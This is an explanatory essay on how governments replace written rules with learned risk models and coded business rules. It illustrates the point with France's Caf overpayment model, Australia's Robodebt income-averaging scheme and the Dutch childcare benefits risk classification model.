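# Replacing written administrative rules with learned judgment in government decisions

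## Written rules, official discretion and learned models

Government offices decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as whether a household qualifies for a benefit, how much tax a worker owes, or whether a traveller gets a visa. In most democracies, officials apply criteria that a legislature or ministry has published in advance. Since the 1960s, agencies have moved much of this work into software, at first by having programmers turn the published criteria into code. Some agencies now use software whose criteria come from a statistical analysis of past cases. No legislature enacted those criteria, and often no person chose them individually.

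Whether replacing written rules with learned judgment improves government decisions depends a good deal on which part of the process changes, and public debate tends to confuse the parts. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing them comes from law and public administration and is older than the software.

### How an office normally reaches a decision

A benefit begins with a statute, a law passed by the legislature that creates the benefit and sets out who may claim it. A minister then makes regulations under the statute that set details such as amounts, dates and definitions. The agency adds guidelines for its staff on common situations. An official applies all of this to one person's file and issues a decision. A person who disagrees can ask the agency to review the decision and, after that, appeal to a tribunal or court. Tax assessments and visa decisions follow much the same steps.

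Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how the Netherlands limited its officials' discretion. A superior often had to sign the decision, and municipal welfare offices used to send draft decisions to their legal staff before issuing them. Dutch law requires an internal objection procedure, and a claimant who loses there can go to the administrative court without hiring a lawyer. These arrangements serve the ideal of legality, which means that an agency may act only on the basis of a law, the law must govern the content of what the agency does, and the agency must apply it.

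### Rules and standards

A written rule is a criterion, published in a law, regulation or official guideline, whose wording fixes the outcome in advance. A standard is a legal test, such as "reasonable needs", whose content an official or judge fills in when deciding a case. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by whether their content is set before or after people act.

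A rule usually takes more work to make than a standard, because someone has to settle the details beforehand. A standard takes more work to use, both for people trying to work out how it applies to them and for whoever has to apply it later. An office with a million similar files therefore has good reason to want rules. Kaplow also separates when the details are settled from how complex they are, so a rule can be one line long or run to a hundred pages of exceptions.

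Marta, an invented claimant, is a freelance translator who applies for an income top-up. Over six months her clients pay her €2,000, €300, nothing, €1,600, €600 and €1,500, an average of €1,000 a month.

Suppose the written rule grants €400 for every month in which the claimant receives less than €1,200. Marta qualifies for February, March and May and gets €1,200. Any two officials will arrive at that figure, and she could have worked it out herself. But one client paid her €850 on 31 January. If that payment had arrived a day later, her income would have been €1,150 in both January and February. She would then have qualified for four months and received €400 more, with the same earnings and needs. Every rule with a sharp cutoff produces some results like this. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases within it.

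Now suppose the law grants the €400 in any month in which the claimant "lacks the means to meet reasonable needs". One official might reason that January's money had to last until April and pay Marta for all six months, €2,400. Another might think that someone with €2,000 in January should have saved some of it, and refuse her claim for February. Both readings are defensible. The standard lets an official allow for the arbitrary timing of the payment, but Marta cannot predict the decision, and another official may decide differently.

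Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in a particular case, for instance whether to waive recovery of an overpayment. Strictly, this differs from applying a standard, where the official judges whether the facts meet a legal test. In daily work the two overlap, and writers on bureaucracy commonly use "discretion" for both.

### From the official to the system designer

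In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have a lot of discretion. He argued that their routines and shortcuts amount to policy, regardless of the statute. Bovens and Zouridis studied what happened to such employees in two Dutch organisations after computers arrived.

Officials in the student grants office used to know many of their applicants and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s to store data and print letters, and automating each step forced it to standardise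 the step before. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. After the detailed Student Finance Act of 1986, clerks typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

Speeding fines made the same change in a single step. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Then the legislature moved such offences into administrative law, with cameras, a central collection agency and a fixed fine for each band of excess speed. A driver could no longer get a reduction for a missing sign, because the law did not allow one and the agency had no means of granting it.

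Bovens and Zouridis see gains from automation. Officials at the student grants office no longer look out of the window to see who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research that found the legal quality of decisions rose strongly in agencies with full software support. But they mainly argue that discretion has passed from the old officials to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn statutory words into definitions and decision trees. For example, the designers of the student finance system coded their own reading of the travel-expenses provisions, and the administrative court rejected it.

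Marta's case has the same gap. The rule refers to money she "receives" in a month, and a programmer has to decide whether that means the day the client sends it or the day the bank credits it. If the client had sent the €850 on 31 January and the bank had credited it on 1 February, the choice would have made a €400 difference to her. If neither the statute nor the guideline covers the point, the programmer is making law on a small point for every claimant.

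If/then rules are far easier to code, and so to automate, than standards that tell an official to weigh interests. Automation can also change the law, since legislatures sometimes adapt or harmonise legal concepts to suit the systems (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). *Automated Discretion*, the chapter that reports this, also qualifies the 2002 thesis that discretion had moved away from front-line staff. Staff who enter the data can still influence a result by how they describe the case, and the chapter cites one study of Dutch agencies which concluded that discretion on the work floor had become hidden rather than moved away. Ministers and senior managers also keep the formal power to approve what designers propose, though according to the chapter nobody has systematically studied how closely they control the design. Data analysts, who look for patterns across all files and suggest which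 ones deserve attention, also have wide latitude.

### How a learned model gets its criteria

People wrote the decision criteria for the Dutch systems of 2002. A learned model is software that gets its criteria from a statistical procedure fitted to past cases. France's family benefits agency, Caf, which pays some 13.8 million households every month, has described one such model in unusual detail in *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). The model produces a risk score, a number used to rank people by how likely they are to have some feature, in this case a large overpayment.

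Its builders began with past cases. Every year the agency draws 6,000 files at random and checks them thoroughly. Two years of these checks supplied 12,000 files with known results, covering October 2021 to March 2023. Drawing files at random helps avoid selective labels, the problem that an agency knows outcomes only for the cases someone chose to check, such as files it already found suspicious.

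Caf then had to choose a training target, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. It chose overpayments totalling at least €600 that had run for at least six months, which occurred in 18% of the sampled files. The six-month minimum keeps the agency from chasing overpayments that would have cleared up by themselves. For the earlier model, which had the same target, Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* quotes a training manual that justified the choice as "neither too rare nor too frequent". This reason concerns statistics and workload. A person's right to a benefit does not depend on the €600 or six-month threshold, and training targets in general may differ from what the law is concerned with. This target also leaves out households that received too little, although arrears owed to claimants make up a quarter of the sums that Caf's checks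 correct. Caf defends the omission by saying that only 10% of underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, against 60% of overpayments.

Caf staff then chose the features, the facts about each file that the model may use. As a general rule, Caf kept a sensitive variable only if benefit law could explain a link between it and overpayment, so staff dropped the claimant's sex and address. They removed nationality because of its sensitivity, even though benefit law sets special conditions for foreign nationals. They also excluded records of earlier checks. Statistical tests then narrowed the remaining variables to 17 in the basic version.

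The fitting itself used logistic regression, a common method that gives each variable a weight, adds the weights up and converts the sum into a probability. A toy version with two variables and invented weights would be:

z = −2.2 + 0.9 (if the person receives the top-up) + 0.8 (if their self-employment changed in the last 24 months)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The procedure finds the weights, here 0.9 and 0.8, that best match the pattern of overpayments in the past files, and nobody sets them as policy. In Caf's real model, too, receiving the in-work top-up and having a recent change in self-employment both raise the score.

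Marta took up freelance work fourteen months ago, so both terms apply, giving a z of −0.5 and a score of about 0.38. Her neighbour, who has the same top-up and monthly receipts but has freelanced for ten years, scores about 0.21. The last step is to apply a threshold. If the office checks everyone above 0.30, it will check Marta but not her neighbour. Even if the scores are accurate on average, about 62 of every 100 people with Marta's score have no large overpayment. A lower threshold finds more errors but also leads to checks on more people who made none, and the right threshold cannot be determined from the data alone.

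The finished model looks more like a rule than a standard by Kaplow's test of timing, because its content exists before Marta's file arrives and Caf then freezes it for several years. It differs from a written rule in how that content came about. The model counts being new to self-employment because this was associated with overpayment in 12,000 files, not because anyone concluded after debate that such people ought to face more checks.

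Models trained on old files can also miss later changes in the law. Caf's previous model, used in its offices from late 2019 until January 2026, relied on data from October 2015 to March 2017, so it took no account of the 2019 reform of the in-work top-up or the 2021 reform of housing aid. When France began to pre-fill income declarations, the agency built two models, one for the period before the change and one for the period after. A later edition of Caf's note gives the formula for combining them, which weights each by the number of months it covers. For a file with a full 24 months of history at the start of January 2026, the weights are 14 months for one model and 10 for the other.

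### Five types of system

"Algorithm" and "AI" can mean anything from a coded formula to a chatbot, and scholars often do not specify which they mean. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, read 91 much-cited papers on AI in government and could not tell what kind of system 50 of them were about. They propose five types, distinguished only where a technical difference changes what a citizen, official or auditor can do.

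| Type | Where the criteria come from | Example in Rystrøm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write them in code | Benefits eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California |
| Glass-box | A procedure learns them from data, and experts can inspect the result | Allegheny County's child-welfare score, from 1 to 20 |
| Black-box | A procedure learns them from data, and even experts cannot meaningfully inspect the result | Amazon's abandoned CV-screening tool |
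| General-purpose | A developer pre-trains a model on broad tasks, and others adapt it | New York City's MyCity chatbot |
| Agentic | A general-purpose model, usually, that also acts step by step in other systems | Estonia's Bürokratt, as its builders plan it |

Everything below the top row is a learned model in the sense used here. Caf's logistic regression, whose weights are published, is a glass-box system.

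Rystrøm and colleagues concede that the difference between glass-box and black-box systems is a matter of degree, since a regression with thousands of variables can be inspected in principle but not understood in practice. Hand-coded systems can also be unclear or unfair. Thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for a person to follow, and a coded rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment could exclude women on maternity leave without any learning from data. The failures of the American eligibility platforms happened mostly because programmers coded the rules wrongly.

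### Coding, imitating and predicting

The typology sorts systems by how they are built, not by what an agency is trying to automate. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three things an agency might be trying to automate.

An agency can code a rule it already has. For Marta, the software would add up each month's receipts and compare the total with €1,200. This makes decisions consistent, apart from the programmers' errors and guesses. It also means that only facts with a field on the form can count. The chapter describes an assessor for a state care programme who recorded that a man had no foot problems, because he was an amputee.

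An agency can instead train a model to imitate its own officials. It would collect their past decisions on freelancers under the "reasonable needs" standard and fit a model that predicts what they would have given Marta. Such a model is attractive because it removes differences between officials. But if officials have habitually refused freelancers in the month after a large payment, the model will do the same while appearing objective. It may also reach similar results using different criteria. In the textbook's example, a model can match teachers' essay marks fairly well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which is a poor test of whether an essay makes sense.

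The remaining possibility is to learn new criteria from outcomes, as Caf does, rather than from an existing rule or officials' judgment. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this predictive optimization and regard it as a radical departure from how institutions normally set their criteria. Rule-makers ordinarily debate which considerations should count and how much. With a predictive model, they debate only which outcome to predict, and an algorithm derives the weights from data. A committee can write considerations such as need or desert directly into a rule, but with a model it has to express them through a single measurable outcome.

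One argument for learned models is that policymakers have to name a target, so they cannot leave their purpose vague. The chapter cites a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang in which American housing authorities, when ranking applicants for assistance, put veterans above households with especially heavy rents and rarely explained why. This is a fair point against hand-written priorities, but naming a target helps only if it matches the agency's real purpose.

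Learning the criteria is also separate from applying them by machine. An official could compute the two-variable score above by hand, and a computer can apply a written rule without any official. A complaint that "a computer decided" may therefore be about where the criteria came from, the absence of a person who could depart from them, or both.

### Selection and entitlement

A selection decision is a choice of whom to check or fast-track, while an entitlement decision fixes a person's payment, debt, visa or level of care. The written rule and the "reasonable needs" standard both determined what Marta was due. Her score of 0.38 only sends her file to an inspector, who then has to apply the benefit rules to it. If she reported her income correctly, she keeps her €1,200.

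Being selected for a check can still mean demands for documents or a home visit. If Marta and her neighbour both forgot to report the same invoice, only Marta will have to pay the money back. In 2024 the French model led to 166,000 checks. That was under 1% of Caf's total, but most of Caf's checks were automatic corrections based on data from other bodies. The model prompted 46% of the checks that inspectors made in person, and 7% of all the checks it prompted ended in a finding of fraud.

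Written rules can also select cases for officials to review, without a learned model. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Officials saw the rest, partly because fraud-risk rules in the software had set those files aside. The tax administration has also used data analysis to give taxpayers with a low-risk profile faster treatment.

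The two kinds of decision can be hard to tell apart in practice. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a committee chapter, counts software as automation if it makes a decision, recommends one to an official, guides the official through the facts and the law, or gathers the facts. In the last three uses, the official nominally has the power to override the system, replacing its result with their own. Where officials hardly ever use that power, a recommendation comes close to being the entitlement decision.

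Real cases mix these types. Caf uses a learned model to select cases, then applies entitlement rules that the legislature wrote. Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, used hand-coded arithmetic and no learned model. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a learned model chose whom to check, but a harsh reading of written law caused most of the harm. Rystrøm and colleagues wrote their typology to stop people confusing one kind of system with another, yet they name a black-box risk model as the likely cause of the Dutch scandal.

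## Robodebt: a coded shortcut in place of the legal test

Robodebt is the popular name for the Australian government's 2015–2019 scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It used a hand-coded system, and anyone could have done the central calculation on paper. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the public inquiry's description of the automation as "a system of business rules" and "extremely rigid". But those rules differed from the ones parliament had enacted, and the government used them to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people without a legal basis.

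### The income test in the Social Security Act

Under the written rule in the Social Security Act 1991, income support depends on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In outline, a claimant can earn a small amount before the payment changes (the free area), and beyond that the payment falls by a fixed share of each further dollar (the taper). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, linked the fortnightly test to the payments' purpose of supporting people in the periods when they need it. Someone who earns nothing this fortnight gets help, whatever they earned six months ago.

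Tax records held much less detail. An employer told the tax office how much it had paid a worker and over what period, and that period could be the whole financial year.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the Centrelink name, had compared the two sets of records for years. Each year it used the comparison to pick about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then checked the file, contacted the claimant and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply exact pay details. Officers occasionally averaged a person's income, usually with that person's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), averaging was legitimate in those conditions, and the Act allows it in a few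 listed circumstances. The data match therefore selected files for review, and an officer decided entitlement after looking at actual pay.

### How averaging created debts

Robodebt combined the two decisions. The software took the total income an employer had reported, divided it evenly over the fortnights in the reported period, often all 26 in the year, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. Where the averaged figure was higher, the department asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply, could not supply acceptable evidence, or agreed that the annual total was correct, the department treated the averaged figures as real income and claimed back the difference in benefit.

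Daniel, an invented claimant, earns A$1,300 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year. He then loses his job, receives benefits for the other 13 and truthfully reports no income. His employer reports A$16,900 for the year. The example assumes that benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above a free area of A$150 a fortnight.

| | Fortnights 1–13 (working, no benefit) | Fortnights 14–26 (on benefit) |
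|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,300 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$650 | A$650 |
| Correct cut in benefit | None, as he received no benefit | A$0 |
| Cut in benefit after averaging | None, as he received no benefit | (650 − 150) × 0.5 = A$250 |
| Resulting debt | None | 13 × 250 = A$3,250 |

Daniel owes nothing, yet averaging gives him a debt of A$3,250. The department could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$3,575. The whole debt arises because averaging moves half his wages from fortnights when he received no benefit into fortnights when he did.

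Suppose that Priya, another invented claimant, earned A$650 in all 26 fortnights and was on benefit for the same 13 as Daniel, but hid her wages. Her employer also reports A$16,900, and she really does owe A$3,250. The tax record is the same in both cases, so no calculation on that record alone can tell them apart. Telling them apart requires payslips or bank statements, which officials looked for under the old process.

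The outcome could also depend on how an employer filled in a form. If Daniel's employer had reported that he worked only for the first half of the year, the software would have spread his wages over those 13 fortnights and produced no debt. Averaging can help the claimant too: under the monthly top-up rule in Marta's case, averaging her receipts would have doubled her payment from €1,200 to €2,400. Averaging amounts to a different rule, which reliably gives the same result as the enacted one only for people with steady earnings.

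Before the scheme began, Human Services' own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff calculated manually. The figure does not show how large the differences were, but it does show that averaging was not a harmless approximation of the officers' work.

### Leaving the claimant to disprove the debt

Robodebt required claimants to disprove debts that the department would previously have had to establish, for periods as long as five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some claimants did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare. Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the department could have demanded the records itself. She also reports evidence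 that some people felt pressured to borrow, or to draw on their pensions early, to pay.

The design made replying harder. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked. In trials in 2015, about 60% of the people contacted did not respond, far more than the budget proposal had assumed, and the new process averaged the income of people who did not respond. People who logged in and confirmed their annual total were not warned that the department would then average it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

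By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system (99,404 people) had debts based on averaging. The department had defended its accuracy with figures showing that about 80% of its letters from July to December 2016 led to a debt, and critics called the remainder a 20% error rate. Both the department and its critics were counting averaged debts as correct. Under the revised version that began in February 2017, about 48% of people who received a letter ended up with no debt, but the process had changed in several ways, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 20%.

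The 10% penalty had an even weaker basis. It required a finding that the person had failed to report a change in income. Officials inferred that failure from the debt, which they had inferred from averaged income.

### Removing officials from the decision

The package of measures that included Robodebt was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department began with 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The system also had programming faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names. Averaging would have produced Daniel's debt even without these faults.

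The Royal Commission saw the removal of human involvement as a key factor in the harm. An officer who telephoned Daniel would have quickly learned that he had lost his job. But involving staff was not enough by itself. In 2015, before the online system was ready, employees manually raised debts from the same tax data when people failed to respond. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors that the process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly, and they did not act. In 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system could average anyone's income, yet averaging was still used in between 52% and 66% of debt calculations over the following three financial years. Before Robodebt, officials had been able to protect claimants because their job was to find out what each person had earned, not just to confirm that nobody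 had replied.

### The legal advice

The idea came from the compliance branch of Human Services, which was under pressure to carry out more checks. In a June 2014 minute, the branch argued that section 1068-G8 of the Act already permitted averaging. The Royal Commission called this a complete misunderstanding, because the section applies only in specific circumstances. Later that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with it.

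In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a brief stating that the plan would need legislative change, and he agreed that the two departments should develop the plan. By 3 March the version prepared for Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that income would be assessed in the same way as before. Cabinet's budget committee approved it on 25 March. An honest version would have had to ask parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years before, and the Royal Commission expected that such a bill would have met strong opposition.

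Investigators later disagreed about individual blame. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The latter's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that a general manager at Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that a deputy secretary at Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial.

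The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had opened an inquiry in early 2017 after heavy public criticism. Social Services then obtained a second internal advice, which said that the government could rely on averaging "as a last resort" when a person had been given a chance to provide information and had not done so. The main defence of the scheme became that an agency has to decide on the best evidence available, and that claimants could always correct it. The advice cited no statute or case, and the Royal Commission answered that the evidence must be capable of proving the point in the first place. An unanswered letter does not make an annual total any better evidence of what a person earned in one fortnight. The defence has some appeal, since an agency cannot let people avoid every debt by ignoring its letters, but the department can still ask the employer when a claimant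 does not reply.

The Ombudsman nevertheless reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the report for the next two years. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services, in draft, that the Act did not permit the government to work out entitlement by averaging. The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised.

### The tribunal decisions

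People who received a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions afresh. From 2016 some of its members began setting the debts aside. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He directed Human Services to obtain the person's fortnightly salary records, using its legal powers if necessary, and not to average again. A department lawyer reviewed the decision and found no error of law and no grounds for appeal.

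The department complied in that case but kept averaging in the rest, and it did the same with other adverse decisions. Social security law required the government to apply its policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and the two departments had agreed on principles for deciding when to appeal on an important point of law. An appeal would have put the question before a higher level of the tribunal, where the department might have lost publicly. In May 2018 the tribunal again ruled against averaging. Social Services dropped its appeal; an internal advice had warned that going ahead would draw public attention to whether the scheme was legal.

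The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so a claimant preparing an appeal could not find out that others had won on the same argument. The department did not tell tribunal members that the earlier rulings existed or that it had not appealed them. Each successful appeal therefore helped only the person who brought it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge's later view that the hardship could have been avoided if the government had either followed these decisions or appealed them.

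### Court cases and settlements

In February 2019 a claimant named Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. The government's own lawyers advised that averaging had no statutory basis in a case like hers. Human Services used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero and hoped this would end the case. In June a second claimant, Deanna Amato, also went to court. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady fortnightly pay. The government settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged data alone, and claimants began a class action the same day. In May 2020 it promised to refund or cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

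The class action settled in November 2020. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy approved the A$112 million settlement and called the scheme "a shameful chapter" in the administration of social security. He declared a debt decision invalid where the payment depended on fortnightly income, the government used averaged tax data to assume that the person had earned more than they reported, and it had no evidence of constant earnings or other support for that assumption. The declaration does not ban all averaging. He thought ministers and senior officials should have seen the problem, but that the evidence did not show they knew the scheme was unlawful. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* notes that almost a third of the people in the class action were not entitled to any money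 from it.

After the Royal Commission uncovered evidence of what officials had known, two claimants sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million to settle that appeal (Robbie, 2025, *‘Largest class action settlement in Australian history’ poised for approval*). Justice Beach approved the new deal on 23 June 2026. The Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) sets aside the operative 2021 orders and adds a claim for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that covers officials who knowingly or recklessly act beyond their powers. It also includes people who suffered a recognised psychiatric illness after a claimant's death, because many documented deaths were connected with a Robodebt. Legal costs of up to A$13.5 million and administration costs of up to A$60 million bring the total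 to as much as A$548.5 million. People should receive their money before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

### How many people and how much money

Published figures for the scale of Robodebt vary because they count different things. Some of the most quoted figures come from the press and politicians, including InDaily's *Judge blasts ‘shameful’ Centrelink robodebt, approves $1.2b settlement* (2021), the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

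| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 866,857 | Mismatches between tax and welfare records for 2010–13, before any review | Royal Commission |
| About 433,000 people, at least A$1.763 billion | People from whom the government unlawfully claimed averaged debts, and the total claimed | Federal Court, 2021 |
| About 381,000 people, A$751 million | Those who paid, and the amount recovered | Federal Court, 2021 |
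| 381,000 people, A$746 million | Refunds following the 2020 decision | Royal Commission |
| 648,000 people | Members of the class action in 2021 | InDaily |
| More than 500,000 people | "Victims", in a government statement | Prime Minister of Australia |
| About 125,000 people | Claimants registered for the 2026 compensation | SBS News |

The court's figure of 433,000 is the best count of people with unlawful debts. It includes some who did owe money, because the Royal Commission accepted that some claimants had been overpaid. The government's figure of more than 500,000 matches none of the court's counts and is probably a loose count of everyone affected by the scheme.

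The Royal Commission also reports that the government wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. That sum almost certainly includes the refunded debts, since it is nearly as large as the court's total for all the debts claimed, so the write-offs and refunds should not be added together. SBS News puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. In its narrower estimate of whether the scheme paid for itself, the Royal Commission put savings at A$406 million by mid-2022, against a budgeted A$4.8 billion, and costs at A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the 2026 settlement.

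### Robodebt as evidence about learned judgment

No part of Robodebt's software was learned from data, so the case provides no evidence about how accurately learned models predict, whether they repeat the biases of past officials, or whether they are too complex to inspect. The only reason claimants could not understand their debts was that the notices left out a short calculation.

The case shows what can happen when an agency replaces the fact the law requires with an inference that nobody enacted. The Act required the department to use what Daniel earned in a given fortnight, but the department used what he would have earned if his pay had been constant. A learned model can create the same kind of gap if it is trained to predict something other than the legal fact, as Caf's is, but Caf uses the score only to choose files for its inspectors. Robodebt treated a mismatch that used to start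 an inquiry as proof of a debt, and an agency could do the same with a risk score.

A better inference might not have solved the problem. If Human Services had fitted a model to the files its officers had already checked, the model might have learned that mismatches among people with short spells on benefit are usually innocent, and it could well have chosen files better than a raw mismatch did. But a prediction based on people like Daniel is not a record of what Daniel earned, and Carney's reasoning seems to rule out a debt that rests on such a prediction alone. The 2021 declaration does not quite settle the matter, because it allows for "other evidence" without specifying whether a statistical prediction could count.

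The savings forecast also contained a mistake close to the problem of selective labels in learned models. Officials assumed that the hundreds of thousands of unreviewed mismatches concealed a great deal of recoverable debt. The Royal Commission pointed out that officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files each year and had probably found most of the money.

The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language, publish the business rules and algorithms for expert scrutiny, and give people a clear route to review. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, fully or in principle, and has since proposed a law on safeguards for automated decisions. Publishing the rules would have made the flaw in Robodebt easier to find,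 since anyone with a year of uneven payslips could have tested the rules. But it might not have stopped the scheme, because the department went on averaging for two years and eight months after Carney identified the flaw in March 2017.

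## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a learned selector and a harsh rule

Between about 2012 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefit, often because of small mistakes, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The scandal led the government to resign in January 2021. The learned model, which many accounts blame for ruining families, only chose which claims to check. Officials then decided what each parent was owed, under a reading of the statute that the country's highest administrative court upheld for years.

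Childcare benefit dates from 2005 and covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The poorest families get back up to 96% of their costs, and high-income families get back 33.3%. Toeslagen, the benefits office, was then a unit of the tax administration. It pays the benefit in advance and settles the final amount later, so a correction often leaves the parent with a debt. The office began to focus on fraud in 2011. It went further after a gang registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and gave them a little cash before taking them home.

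### The risk classification model

Toeslagen built its risk classification model in 2013 for childcare benefit and housing benefit. It used the model every month from April 2013 to November 2019, when it moved the staff to a backlog of objections and complaints. Managers formally abandoned the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law.

The fullest official description of the model is *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter the finance ministry sent to parliament on 26 November 2021. The office began with past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Staff proposed indicators such as income, benefit debts, number of children and distance from home to the nursery, and the fitting procedure kept those that helped separate correct from incorrect claims. Unlike Caf, the office regularly refitted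 its model to new examples, so the indicators and weights changed over the years.

Every month the model gave each claim a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials received as many of the highest-scoring new claims and changes to existing claims as they had time to check. For childcare benefit, this came to 26,054 selections from 2014 to 2019, or roughly 370 a month.

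The training examples were a poor sample of all claims. In a second letter dated 8 December, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the Ministerie van Financiën wrote that the first version of the model learned partly from cases in a forerunner of the tax administration's fraud register. Later versions learned from files the model had selected and from the claims of people on a watch list, all of which went to an official. The office also added some randomly chosen claims, which would have reduced the problem of selective labels but not removed it.

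The training target was also weak because "incorrect" meant that an official had found the claim incorrect, and until October 2019 officials could reject a whole claim over one missing document. A parent who owed her nursery €50 could therefore get the same label as a parent who had claimed for a nursery that did not exist. Parents who paid only a small share of the costs themselves often received high scores, because officials had found more errors in their claims.

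Officials who received a flagged file saw neither the score nor the reason for it. They checked the claim against the legal conditions and asked for documents if something looked wrong. The office's system stored these checks under the heading "high risk", and an official who could see it would have known that a file was suspect, but not why. During the check, a new claimant could wait several months for any money, while existing claimants kept their old payment but had to wait for any increase.

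### Nationality and income

One indicator recorded whether the claimant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Staff had proposed the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in their experience, foreign claimants made more mistakes. Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch, so the model did not single out dual nationals, contrary to some accounts. Nationality alone could not give a claim one of the highest scores.

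The model also gave higher scores to people with low incomes, which the tax administration acknowledged in 2021, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*. In April 2022 Toeslagen compared the people whose childcare claims officials had checked with everyone who received the benefit:

| | Selected with the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
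| Average yearly income of the claimant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median age of the citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

The office said part of the pattern arose because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest debts. This is reasonable, but it does not explain why the indicators included the age of a person's citizen service number, which residents need for dealing with the government. The office's documentation describes this indicator as a way to tell how long someone had been in the Netherlands.

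The office dropped nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The ministry attributes this to better information for claimants, some of it in other languages. The age of the service number, which carries much of the same information, may also have made the nationality indicator redundant.

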